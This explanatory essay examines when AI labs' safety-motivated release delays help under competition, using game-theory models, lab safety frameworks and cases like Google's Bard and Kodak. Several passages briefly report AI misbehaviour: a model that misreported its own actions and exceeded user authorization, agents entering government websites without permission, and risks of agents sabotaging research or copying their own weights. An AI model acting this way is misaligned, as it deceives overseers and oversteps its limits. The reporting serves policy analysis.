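# Withholding technology on safety grounds under competition: what past cases imply for AI labs

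## What withholding a technology means

Withholding a technology means not releasing it even though it works and its developer could release it. The firm may wait a few months, limit access to a small group of users, or drop the product for good. Companies in many industries have done this, sometimes to protect their own sales and sometimes because they feared what buyers might do with the product. People now argue publicly about the practice in artificial intelligence because developers are holding models back on safety grounds while competing hard with one another.

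Google unveiled LaMDA, the language model behind its chatbot, in 2021, but had not opened it to the general public when its rival OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022 (date from LIMSWiki's *ChatGPT*). That December, Google's leaders told staff that the company had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. Sixty-eight days after ChatGPT's release, Google's chief executive announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA (Pichai, 2023, *An important next step on our AI journey*). Trusted testers got access at once, and the public was to follow "in the coming weeks". *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* (Bove, 2023) described Bard as the company's answer to ChatGPT.

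Google's stated worry was largely about harm to itself. Suppose instead that a developer withholds a model because it expects the model to hurt other people. If a rival then releases a comparable model, customers move to it and the public faces about the same danger, perhaps from a company that took less care. When, if ever, does delaying a release on safety grounds achieve anything under competition? According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a 2026 petition, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they accepted that no single lab could slow down by itself under "intense competitive pressure".

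### The forms it takes

The definition excludes products that do not work and products that a regulator forbids. It includes a model that performs well but fails the developer's own safety tests, since only the developer's decision stops the launch. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company did so because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as its head of safety systems put it. *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the model had regressed on two tests: it did not always report accurately what it had done, and it sometimes continued a task beyond what the user had authorized.

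Release comes in degrees. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access, from least to most open: fully closed systems, which the public may not know exist; staged release; a hosted website; a programming interface that other software can call; downloadable systems; and fully open systems. Unlike the hosted levels, the downloadable ones give users the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model independently. A model that any member of the public can use counts as released even if the developer keeps its weights private.

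Releasing a system also doesn't determine who can use it. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release from access, which it describes in terms of resources, ease of use and usefulness. For example, OpenAI built ChatGPT from a model in a series that had finished training early in 2022, and offered it free through a simple chat window (OpenAI, 2022). A firm can therefore limit access considerably by withholding only the convenient version of a system.

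The simplest form of withholding is delay, in which the firm moves the release to a later date that it may or may not name. In a staged release, the firm releases the technology in steps, by version or by group of users, and watches for harm between steps. OpenAI released four sizes of its language model GPT-2 this way over nine months in 2019, while its own researchers and outside partners studied the risks. Solaiman found no standard interval between stages, and thought that serious research on social effects needs at least weeks and sometimes years. The firm also has to keep whatever it hasn't yet released secure. In 2022, Stability AI first hosted its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to release the weights later, but somebody leaked them after twelve days.

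Restricted access gives a technology only to vetted users. It may be one step in a staged release, as with Bard's trusted testers, or it may have no planned end. Much of its value comes from having users reach the model through an interface that the developer controls, so the developer can enforce rules, monitor use and cut people off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), following the researcher Toby Shevlane, describes this as structured access. Vetting works much less well for downloadable models, because an approved user can pass the files to somebody else.

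Permanent abandonment is hard to distinguish from delay when it happens. Beaumont described GPT-6.1 Astra as delayed, while the Otago Daily Times ran the headline *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). 吕 wrote "postpones" in the title and "gives up" in the text. Outsiders can usually tell which description was right only from what the firm does later.

A safety argument against all of these forms is that releasing a system can reveal problems its developer does not know about. OpenAI hoped users would report such problems when it presented ChatGPT as a step in "iterative deployment", in which it releases successive systems and applies what it learns from each to the next. That seems a reasonable way to find small, correctable errors, but it is a poor way to find out whether a model can help someone build a weapon. A developer also cannot recall weights that the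 public has already downloaded.

### Pausing release, pausing training and limiting internal use

A company that holds back a model's release can still use the model internally and train a stronger one. Release, internal use and further training are separate decisions, and a headline about a "pause" may refer to any of them.

Pausing release keeps the model away from outside users. This guards against misuse by outsiders, such as cybercrime or the wide spread of knowledge about weapons, and against faults that would do damage once millions of people relied on the product. The developer gives up sales, users and their feedback, but keeps whatever advantage the model brings to its own work.

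That advantage can be large. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organization that developed it. Stix and colleagues expect its most valuable use to be automating AI research. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, Axios reported. Stix and colleagues also expect that companies may start offering outsiders less for competitive gain. If they are right, a developer can keep a model from the public, describe this as caution, and use the model to widen its lead.

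Internal use also carries risks that pausing a release does not address. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies often run "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request, and give them permissions that no customer gets, such as changing experimental code or launching training runs. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists risks such as employees misusing a model, or an AI agent sabotaging research or copying its own weights out of the company's computers. Limiting internal use addresses these risks but slows research. There are few public examples of developers doing so, though they would be hard to spot because outsiders learn about internal use mostly from what companies choose to disclose.

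Pausing training keeps a company from creating a more capable model. METR considers training the least reversible of the three activities. A company can end the risks from using a model by taking it offline or forbidding staff to use it, but once the weights exist, someone may steal them. A training pause therefore guards against theft of the next model and misbehavior by it, but does not reduce the risks from existing weights. Most of the harm to the company comes later, through delayed products and perhaps a lost lead.

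OpenAI took two of these steps within about a week in September 2026. It paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorization. It said that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It then held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it already had, because of that model's test results.

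California drew a similar line in SB 53, an advanced AI law enacted on September 29, 2025. Under the law, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, according to the bill analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The definition of catastrophic risk is wider and covers "development, storage, use, or deployment". Large developers must therefore summarize for the state the risks they find when using their models internally, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

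### Developers, frameworks and thresholds

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. That level changes as the field advances, so SB 53 uses a fixed threshold. The law applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

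Most frontier developers have published a safety framework, a policy that sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's framework has two such thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before deploying it. A model reaches "Critical" if, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development too, and must halt further development until it has specified them. Reaching "High" can therefore trigger a release pause, and reaching "Critical" can trigger a training pause.

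METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve companies' policies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 have conditions for halting both deployment and development. Amazon, xAI and the Korean company Naver have conditions only for halting deployment, Magic and NVIDIA only for halting development, and Cohere has neither. Google DeepMind also reviews large-scale internal use when a model could substantially speed up AI research.

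These are mostly promises to delay. Amazon promises not to deploy a model above its threshold until it has found adequate safeguards, and Microsoft promises to pause until methods of reducing the risk are sufficient. The promises also leave room for judgment. At OpenAI, for example, leadership makes the final decision on deployment and may accept whatever risk remains. Companies also rewrite their promises. METR's count included version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, while Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, with an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

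### What it would mean for a release norm to survive

A release norm is a shared expectation among developers about what must be true before a technology is released. A law binds developers whether or not they agree with it, and the state can punish violations; under SB 53, for example, the attorney general can seek civil penalties. A contract binds the parties that accepted its terms, and they can hold each other to them. A letter on the site of the New York State Assembly (2026) urged all frontier laboratories to negotiate something closer to a contract, a joint "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. A norm has weaker backing, mainly reputation, the opinion of staff and customers, and each developer's belief that the others will comply.

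It is debatable whether AI has a release norm. Solaiman wrote in 2023 that no standards body existed to form a consensus on responsible release, and cited a survey in which only about half of language-processing researchers thought professionals should be responsible for misuse of systems they had released. Since then, developers have converged on publishing safety policies. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic did so first, eleven companies followed, and legislators in California, New York and the European Union built on these policies. Developers agree less on what the policies should contain, so a model that passes one company's policy could fail another's. One of xAI's conditions for deployment is that the model be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK, whereas most of the other companies rely far less on numerical cutoffs.

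Similar conduct is also weak evidence of a shared expectation. Solaiman found that developers, especially large companies, limited access to language models more often after GPT-2. But firms also keep parts of their systems secret to protect intellectual property and stay ahead of competitors, and they would do that even without a norm.

A norm survives if most developers comply with it, others notice breaches, and developers keep complying after the first rival ignores it. Compliance matters most from developers that would gain by breaking the norm, since one with nothing ready to launch gives up nothing by waiting. Breaches are fairly easy to notice when they involve releases, which users, researchers and journalists all see, and much harder when they involve training or internal use. A norm about releases is therefore more likely to survive than one about training or internal use.

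The last condition is the hardest to meet. When one developer stops following the norm, the others have less reason to wait, because the danger is already out in the world and waiting puts them at a greater disadvantage. The norm survives if they still insist on the same conditions for their next release. A rival's launch breaches the norm, and so tests it, only if the rival skipped the agreed precautions. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day the news about GPT-6.1 Astra came out, but with protections against cyberattacks that it had previously kept for stronger models, 吕 reported.

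The usefulness of a norm also depends on more than how long it lasts. Developers could keep to an undemanding norm for years without protecting anyone, while a stricter one that collapsed after eight months might still have given software companies time to fix their products.

### Timidity and caution

Strategic timidity is withholding a technology chiefly because release would threaten the firm's own revenue or reputation. Principled caution is withholding it chiefly because release would harm other people, and accepting the harm to the firm. Most real cases mix the two, so it is hard to tell them apart from the decision alone. OpenAI accepted some harm to itself when it gave up an October launch over safety tests, but it did so after a run of embarrassing incidents and a day before AI executives were to meet the president. Google's executives feared for a search advertising business worth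 more than $200 billion, according to Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened*. They also worried that the chatbot would give convincing but wrong answers, which would mislead users as well as embarrass the company.

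## Why competition makes a delay costly, and how costly

A firm that waits while a rival releases may lose revenue, users, staff, investment or influence. This loss is its competitive penalty. Economists and AI researchers study the problem with simple game-theory models, in which each firm's payoff depends on both firms' choices. These models leave out a great deal and use mostly invented numbers, but they help researchers work out what would have to be true for waiting to make sense.

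### A single choice

Suppose two firms have finished comparable models, and both models have a safety problem that more work could reduce. Each firm must decide whether to release now or wait without knowing what the other will do. In the table, a higher number is better for the firm, and Firm A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Firm B waits | Firm B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A waits** | 8, 8 | 1, 10 |
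| **Firm A releases** | 10, 1 | 4, 4 |

Firm A does better by releasing, whatever Firm B does. If B waits, A gets 10 by releasing and 8 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 4 by releasing and 1 by waiting. B is in the same position, so both release and get 4 each, although each would get 8 if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging promises to wait doesn't change the result, because each firm would still gain by breaking its promise.

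The payoffs include only what the firms care about. The people a model harms may not be its customers and may have no way to make the developer compensate them. Waiting could therefore matter a great deal to the public even if it hardly matters to the firms.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) analysed a general version of this table in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, while working at OpenAI. They define cooperation as maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, which firms can do while still competing on everything else. They identify five factors that make cooperation more likely. One is each firm's trust that the other will cooperate. The other four correspond to the payoffs in the table: a higher value for waiting together (the 8), a smaller loss from waiting alone (the 1), a smaller gain from releasing alone (the 10), and a worse outcome when both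 release (the 4).

With these payoffs, trusting B to wait does not give A enough reason to wait too. Let p be the probability A assigns to B waiting. A should wait only if 8p + 1(1 − p) is greater than 10p + 4(1 − p). No probability satisfies that condition, so at least one of the payoffs has to change before A should wait.

Askell and colleagues asked why drug companies, which like AI labs gain from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and market forces make safety failures expensive for the companies responsible. They expected these pressures to be weaker in AI, partly because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is.

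### When a firm would wait if its rival did

Suppose releasing alone is worth 7 instead of 10, perhaps because a harmful launch would bring lawsuits. If B waits, A now prefers to wait too, since 8 is more than 7. If B releases, A still prefers to release. Both waiting and both releasing are therefore stable outcomes. This is called a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can leave to catch a hare alone.

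With 7 in place of 10 in the condition above, A should wait if it is more than 75% confident that B will. If waiting alone were worth 3 instead of 1, perhaps because the government gave a contract to the firm that waited, the threshold would fall to 50%. In a stag hunt, then, good evidence that a rival will wait can be enough to make a firm wait too, whereas a prisoner's dilemma needs a penalty or reward that changes what the firms want to do.

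Axios called AI developers' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that the usual case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) has this structure, but disputes the payoffs it assumes. It argues that racing raises several kinds of risk, that the prize may be smaller than supporters believe, and that one side's racing makes the other side more likely to race. If that is right, racing may not even benefit the side that races.

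The answer may depend on how dangerous the technology is to the firms themselves. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose development work could cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Each firm compares the proportional gain in profit from further development with the rate at which disaster strikes. If another year's development would raise profits by 20% and carry a 5% risk of disaster, the firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is high relative to the gain, the firm prefers to stop if its rival stops and to continue if its rival continues.

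*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) contains a similar calculation for two developers that are either always safe or always unsafe. An unsafe developer facing a safe one earns about twice what it would earn if both were safe, unless an accident wipes out its winnings. If the chance of such an accident is below about 52%, the only stable outcome is for both to be unsafe. Between 52% and 92%, it is also stable for both to be safe. Those are very high risks for a firm to run, although the thresholds depend on the payoffs the experiment's designers chose.

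Both results assume that the developer bears the risks. A model that helps criminals attack hospitals may do little damage to its developer, so developers of such models could remain in a prisoner's dilemma however serious the harm. Liability law could change that by making developers pay for the harm their models cause.

Statements by the companies' leaders don't settle whether the firms are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. When asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied, "I think so," as Fudenberg and Koh recount. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he would prefer that as well. This preference fits both games, because firms in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer waiting together (a payoff of 8) to releasing together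 (4), though they would then be tempted to cheat. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement is very hard to get. That fits the prisoner's dilemma better, because in a stag hunt a firm that trusts its rivals to wait doesn't need enforcement.

### When the choice repeats

AI developers make release decisions several times a year, so a firm that releases while its rival waits may be worse off later. Suppose the two firms repeat the original game, in which releasing alone yields 10, with no known last round. Both wait until one discovers that the other has released, and after that both release in every period. Let T be the payoff from releasing alone, R the payoff when both wait and P the payoff when both release. The discount factor δ is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period.

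A firm that keeps waiting gets R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A firm that breaks ranks gets T for the k periods that its rival takes to notice, and P from then on. That is worth [T(1 − δ<sup>k</sup>) + Pδ<sup>k</sup>]/(1 − δ). Waiting is stable if the first total is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to:

δ<sup>k</sup> ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the payoffs in the table, the right-hand side is 2/6, or one third. If the rival notices after one period, δ must be at least 0.33, so even a fairly impatient firm would wait. The minimum rises to 0.69 if detection takes three periods and 0.83 if it takes six, because a firm that cheats has longer to collect 10 before its payoff drops to 4. A larger prize also makes restraint harder. If releasing alone were worth 20, δ would have to be at least 0.75 with detection after one period and 0.91 with detection after three.

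The discount factor reflects both a firm's impatience and the chance that the contest will end. Suppose a firm values the next period at 95% of this one, but sees a 30% chance in each period that some developer will gain a decisive lead and end the contest. Its effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67, which is too low to support waiting if detection takes three periods. Askell and colleagues similarly point out that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a one-off game. They add that some forgiveness is useful, since a misunderstanding could otherwise end cooperation for good.

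The condition leaves out the payoff from waiting alone because a firm thinking of cheating would not be the one left waiting. But that payoff matters when a firm is first deciding whether to wait and does not know whether its rival will.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a richer version, in which two firms can change their speed of development at any time while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Danger begins once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. The paper uses "pacing" to mean that neither firm advances faster than safety does. The threat of permanent racing can keep both firms pacing if each would earn more when both pace than when both race, and if the danger isn't so great that the threat stops being credible.

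They then assume that a firm's internal progress stays hidden for a fixed time. Pacing fails at low levels of risk and can hold at high levels, however long or short this lag is. In between, the outcome depends on how quickly a firm detects its rival's progress, because a firm that races in secret builds a lead that its rival cannot take away after finding out. Transparency can therefore help sustain restraint only if the firms already share an interest in it.

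In their model, even a small gain in profit may be enough to make a firm race. One numerical example uses a risk level at which both pacing and racing are possible outcomes. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. Racing earns only about 1.5% more, but a profit-maximizing firm would still choose it.

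### What a race does to safety work

Firms also choose how much safety work to do before they finish. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

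A safe success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, the losers get 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team does not mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams. But the cut also adds a disaster risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n. The gain and the added risk balance when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), which rises with the number of teams and with enmity. It falls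 as μ rises, because when μ is large, skill decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Information changes the result considerably. The table shows the probability of disaster when e = 1 and μ = 2, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
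| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Teams that know nothing about anyone's capability all choose the same moderate level of safety. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind. More teams usually mean more risk, but adding teams can lower the risk when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

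Information about rivals is dangerous in the race model, even though fast detection helped in the repeated game, because the two involve different kinds of information. In the race model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, and they choose their safety level only once, so nobody can respond to a rival's conduct. In the repeated game, players learn whether a rival has kept its word. Ideally, a developer would prove that it is respecting a limit without revealing how close it is to its next model. That may be difficult, since an inspection that shows one will often show the other.

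### Choosing a release date

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models release more directly. Two firms each work on a product that improves with time, quickly at first and then more slowly. The first to release takes a share α of the market, which is more than half, and the other gets the rest. Each firm wants to keep improving its product but fears coming second. In equilibrium, both release as soon as going first is worth as much as following later with a better product.

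In Qi's baseline case, where α is 0.7, a firm with no rival would release at time 2.40 on the model's scale, while two competing firms would release at 0.38. The best time for society is 2.64. Solving Qi's equations with α at 0.6 gives a two-firm release time of about 0.72, and adding a third firm to the baseline case gives about 0.17. So even a modest first-mover advantage can eliminate most of the time both firms would have liked to spend on the product. Qi also finds that public commitments to wait can restore much of that time if rivals can detect and punish a breach, and that this is easier when the first-mover advantage is small.

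In the model, a better product is always less harmful. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that makes things up, but wrong for an AI system that is dangerous because it is good at finding flaws in software, since developing it further could make it more dangerous. In that case, a delay would help only if somebody used the time to build safeguards or repair the software.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how much one developer can achieve by slowing its research. The model covers a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing labs complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A common rule for all three would extend it to 69 months and reduce the probability to 4.1%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow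 down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

Gan presents these numbers as a scenario. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the competition so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research. The model leaves customer revenue out of the labs' payoffs, so it is informative about slowing research but not very informative about holding back a finished product.

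### What a delay buys

The benefit of waiting alone depends on how soon a rival releases something comparable. Call the interval between the firm's decision to withhold and that release the substitution time. Suppose that rivals arrive at a constant rate λ, so that the average substitution time is 1/λ, and that the firm plans to wait for a time d. The public is protected until a rival releases or the firm does, whichever happens sooner. The chance that no rival has released by time t is e<sup>−λt</sup>, and adding up these chances over the whole wait gives the expected protection:

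(1 − e<sup>−λd</sup>)/λ

As an invented example, let the average substitution time be six months.

| Planned wait | Expected protection | Chance that a rival releases first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.4 months | 39% |
| 6 months | 3.8 months | 63% |
| 12 months | 5.2 months | 86% |
| No end date | 6.0 months | 100% |

The early months of a delay provide the most protection. If the firm loses $50 million for each month it waits, a three-month delay costs about $64 million per month of protection, and a twelve-month delay costs about $116 million. A firm that stops waiting once a rival releases would avoid some of this cost but would still come second. More competitors also shorten the protection. With two independent rivals, each taking six months on average, a planned wait of six months provides only 2.6 months of protection.

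The formula treats λ as fixed, but announcing a delay may speed rivals up. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding 2026) models a lab that can publish proof of a dangerous capability so that defenders can prepare. Dangerous capabilities are more common in advanced projects, so the warning is also evidence to a rival that the lab has made progress, and the rival may work faster to catch up. In the example above, if an announcement cut the average substitution time from six months to four, a six-month wait would gain 3.1 months instead of 3.8.

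According to Ding, labs with the most to lose from pursuit therefore stay silent more often. This limits the effect, because a warning then reveals less about the sender's progress. Ding also finds that if a lab's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk even though some provoke pursuit, because a lab that expected its warning to do more harm than good would keep quiet. If warnings earn outside rewards, they may no longer reduce the overall risk, since a lab might publish a harmful warning for the reward.

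There is some evidence that developers respond to news of this kind. Ding notes that OpenAI reported starting a focused effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. That was a mathematical race with no safety warning, so it shows only that rumours of progress can quickly redirect a competitor's work.

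A delay of some months also does little good unless somebody uses the time. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, model a contest between attackers who exploit software flaws and defenders who repair them. Defenders have more to do, since they must find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. They are no better off on balance if both sides get a stronger AI model at once, and they gain no advantage if neither side gets it, but getting it first does help them. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, the paper's preferred head start is 24 weeks, which reduces the modelled frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27.

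Landolt and colleagues leave competition between labs for future work, but it considerably shortens the head start defenders can expect. If a rival would release a comparable model after six months on average, a planned head start of 168 days (about 5.5 months) gives defenders an expected 3.6 months. The choice of 168 days is itself uncertain, because the researchers got their model's capability figures from five simulated experts, all running on an OpenAI model, and because the best length depends on what each week of delay costs the lab.

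### How large the penalty is

The cost of delay is the weakest point in all of this work. Landolt and colleagues could find no public data to estimate it from, so they tried a range of values and picked one from the middle. The 70% market share in Qi's model is an assumption, and Gan worked backwards from an assumed racing speed to the strength of competition that would produce it. These models show how the decision to wait depends on the cost of delay, but they can't be evidence that the cost is large.

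Research on other markets supports arguments both for and against moving first. Askell and colleagues, drawing on Lieberman and Montgomery (1988), write that the first company to develop a technology can gain lasting advantages. It may be able to patent its invention or keep it secret, make it hard for customers to switch, and secure scarce inputs before others want them. In AI, those inputs include hardware, data and skilled researchers.

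Followers have advantages too, since they can copy the pioneer's research at little cost, learn from its customers what buyers want, and invest once the regulations are clearer. Askell and colleagues cite Markides and Geroski (2004) and Querbes and Frenken (2017) for the view that these advantages often outweigh the pioneer's. They offer no estimate of their own and say their paper analyzes the more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

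Averages from other industries could mislead even if they all agreed. Comparing surviving pioneers with surviving followers overstates the benefit of being first, because it leaves out the pioneers that failed. Being first is also different from being a few months earlier. A firm that withholds a finished model for one quarter has already paid for its research and can launch at short notice, so it is in a much better position than a company that enters a market years late.

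Recent AI releases suggest that technical leads are short. Qi notes that in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on key benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. That November, OpenAI released GPT-5.1, and xAI, Google and Anthropic released leading models on the 17th, 18th and 24th respectively. Qi argues that this clustering confirms the timing model, but companies might also release models close together because they bought the same generation of chips at about the same time.

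When technical leads are short, a firm that waited can more easily catch up in quality, but it may not win back users who have got used to another product. Leading firms also treat being overtaken as harmful. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini passed ChatGPT on important benchmarks, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared an internal "Code Red" and moved resources away from planned products.

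When a firm's lead is short, delaying alone also protects the public only briefly, because the rivals who could take its customers will soon release similar technology. A firm that waits alone loses least and protects the public longest when no rival is close. When several are close, it risks losing customers for a few weeks of safety, which do little good unless the firm can fix something important in that time.

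How much a firm loses by holding back should also depend on what it stops doing. Slowing research could be more serious than delaying a release, because AI that speeds up AI research could turn a small lead into a large one. Even so, the delay can be proportionally smaller than the cut in research. In Gan's model, a lab that cuts the share of its computing power devoted to research from 50% to 25% finishes the takeoff period after 22.1 months instead of 18, because its total computing power keeps growing. Those four months could still be decisive if the first lab to finish takes most of the market. If customers switch easily and followers catch up quickly, a firm may gain little more by releasing while others wait than by waiting with them. A modest amount of liability would then be enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each firm prefers to wait if the others do.

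## Firms that held back products to protect themselves

In the models above, a firm usually gives something up by waiting. But a firm that already earns a lot from an older product may be better off waiting, because a launch could take sales from that product or damage a valuable brand. Such a firm may hold back a working technology, without considering the public's interest, until a rival forces it to launch. People often cite Kodak's digital camera, Bell Labs' answering machine and Google's chatbot as examples, although the popular stories about Kodak and Bell Labs are partly wrong.

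### Why an established firm may prefer to wait

A new product adds less to an established firm's profits than to a newcomer's, because it replaces some of the profit the firm was already making. Economists call this the replacement effect, an idea from Kenneth Arrow's 1962 work.

Suppose an established firm makes a profit of $100 million a year from an old product. A new product would bring in $130 million a year and cost $60 million a year to launch and run, so a newcomer would make $70 million a year from it. If the established firm launched it, its profit on the old product would fall to $20 million a year. Its total profit would be 130 + 20 − 60 = $90 million a year, less than it makes now, so it doesn't launch the new product.

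This reasoning works only if nobody else launches. If a newcomer does, the established firm is left with $20 million. Let q be the firm's estimate of the probability of this, and suppose that launching first would keep the newcomer out. Waiting is then worth 100(1 − q) + 20q million dollars, which is less than $90 million when q is above 12.5%. Even a fairly small chance of competition can therefore outweigh the replacement effect. If a firm holds back a profitable product for years, it probably believes that no rival is close or that it can keep rivals out.

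Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, estimated the size of the effect among makers of hard disk drives between 1981 and 1998, when desktop computers moved from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives and established makers switched more slowly than new entrants. An earlier draft with the same title, Igami (2011), explains the method. Igami estimated how readily buyers would swap one size for the other and how much profit firms made, then inferred the cost of introducing the new drive from when firms chose to do it. Finally, Igami simulated the industry again with firms ignoring one incentive at a time.

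Sales lost from the old product to the new one explained at least 57% of the gap between established firms and entrants in the published version (51% in the draft). Established firms held back even though they could introduce the new drive more cheaply than entrants and had strong reasons to do so first. Some of what looks like bureaucratic slowness may therefore be a sensible defence of profits. But the figure comes from a model of one industry, where the two drives did the same job for the same buyers. The effect should be weaker when a new product mostly does something the old one can't.

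An established firm also tends to lose more than a start-up if its product goes wrong. Suppose a chatbot has a 10% chance of causing a scandal that costs its maker 1% of a year's revenue. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022. Alphabet's expected loss would be about $283 million. A start-up with revenue of $10 million would expect to lose $10,000, and the publicity might even bring it customers.

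As a product improves, a firm that held it back for fear of embarrassment should become more willing to launch it, but a firm protecting an older product may become less willing, because a better replacement would take more of the older product's sales.

### Kodak's digital camera

Steve Sasson, a Kodak engineer, built the first portable digital camera in 1975. The fact-checking site Snopes rates the popular story that Kodak invented the digital camera that year and hid it to protect its film business as a mixture of true and false. The camera weighed 8 pounds and took 23 seconds to record one black-and-white picture on a cassette tape, then another 23 seconds to play it back on a television, according to the Associated Press' *Digital, delayed*. The picture measured 100 by 100 pixels. Sasson showed the camera to executives over the following year, and Kodak received a patent on it in 1978,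 which strongly suggests the company wasn't trying to keep the invention secret.

Kodak had ordinary commercial reasons for not selling the camera. *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025) reports that the company doubted customers wanted to look at photographs on a television, and that it considered the resolution too low and the cost too high. Sasson guessed that the technology would take 15 to 20 years to become a commercial product.

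The experience of Kodak's rivals suggests that these doubts were reasonable. Sony, which had no film business to protect, demonstrated an electronic still camera in 1981 and expected to sell it for about $660. Low image quality, a high price and efforts to agree on a standard disk delayed its launch by six years. Canon began selling an electronic camera in 1986, for $2,595. Annual worldwide sales of digital cameras did not reach a million until 1999. The replacement effect can therefore explain little of Kodak's decision in 1975, since the camera could not yet have replaced film for anyone.

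Protecting film sales probably mattered more to Kodak later. Snopes quotes a New York Times report that Kodak's marketing department told Sasson it could sell his prototypes but wouldn't, because they would reduce film sales. The Associated Press also blames a reluctance to phase out film, and notes that Kodak did not sell digital cameras to the mass market until 2001.

Kodak nevertheless spent heavily on digital photography. It built the first sensor with more than a million pixels in 1986 and launched a digital camera for professionals in 1991. That camera cost $20,000 or more, so it did not threaten sales of film for holiday photos, and Kodak had sold only 974 cameras in the series by 1994. Kodak did well for a time after it entered the mass market, and it led digital camera sales in the United States in 2004.

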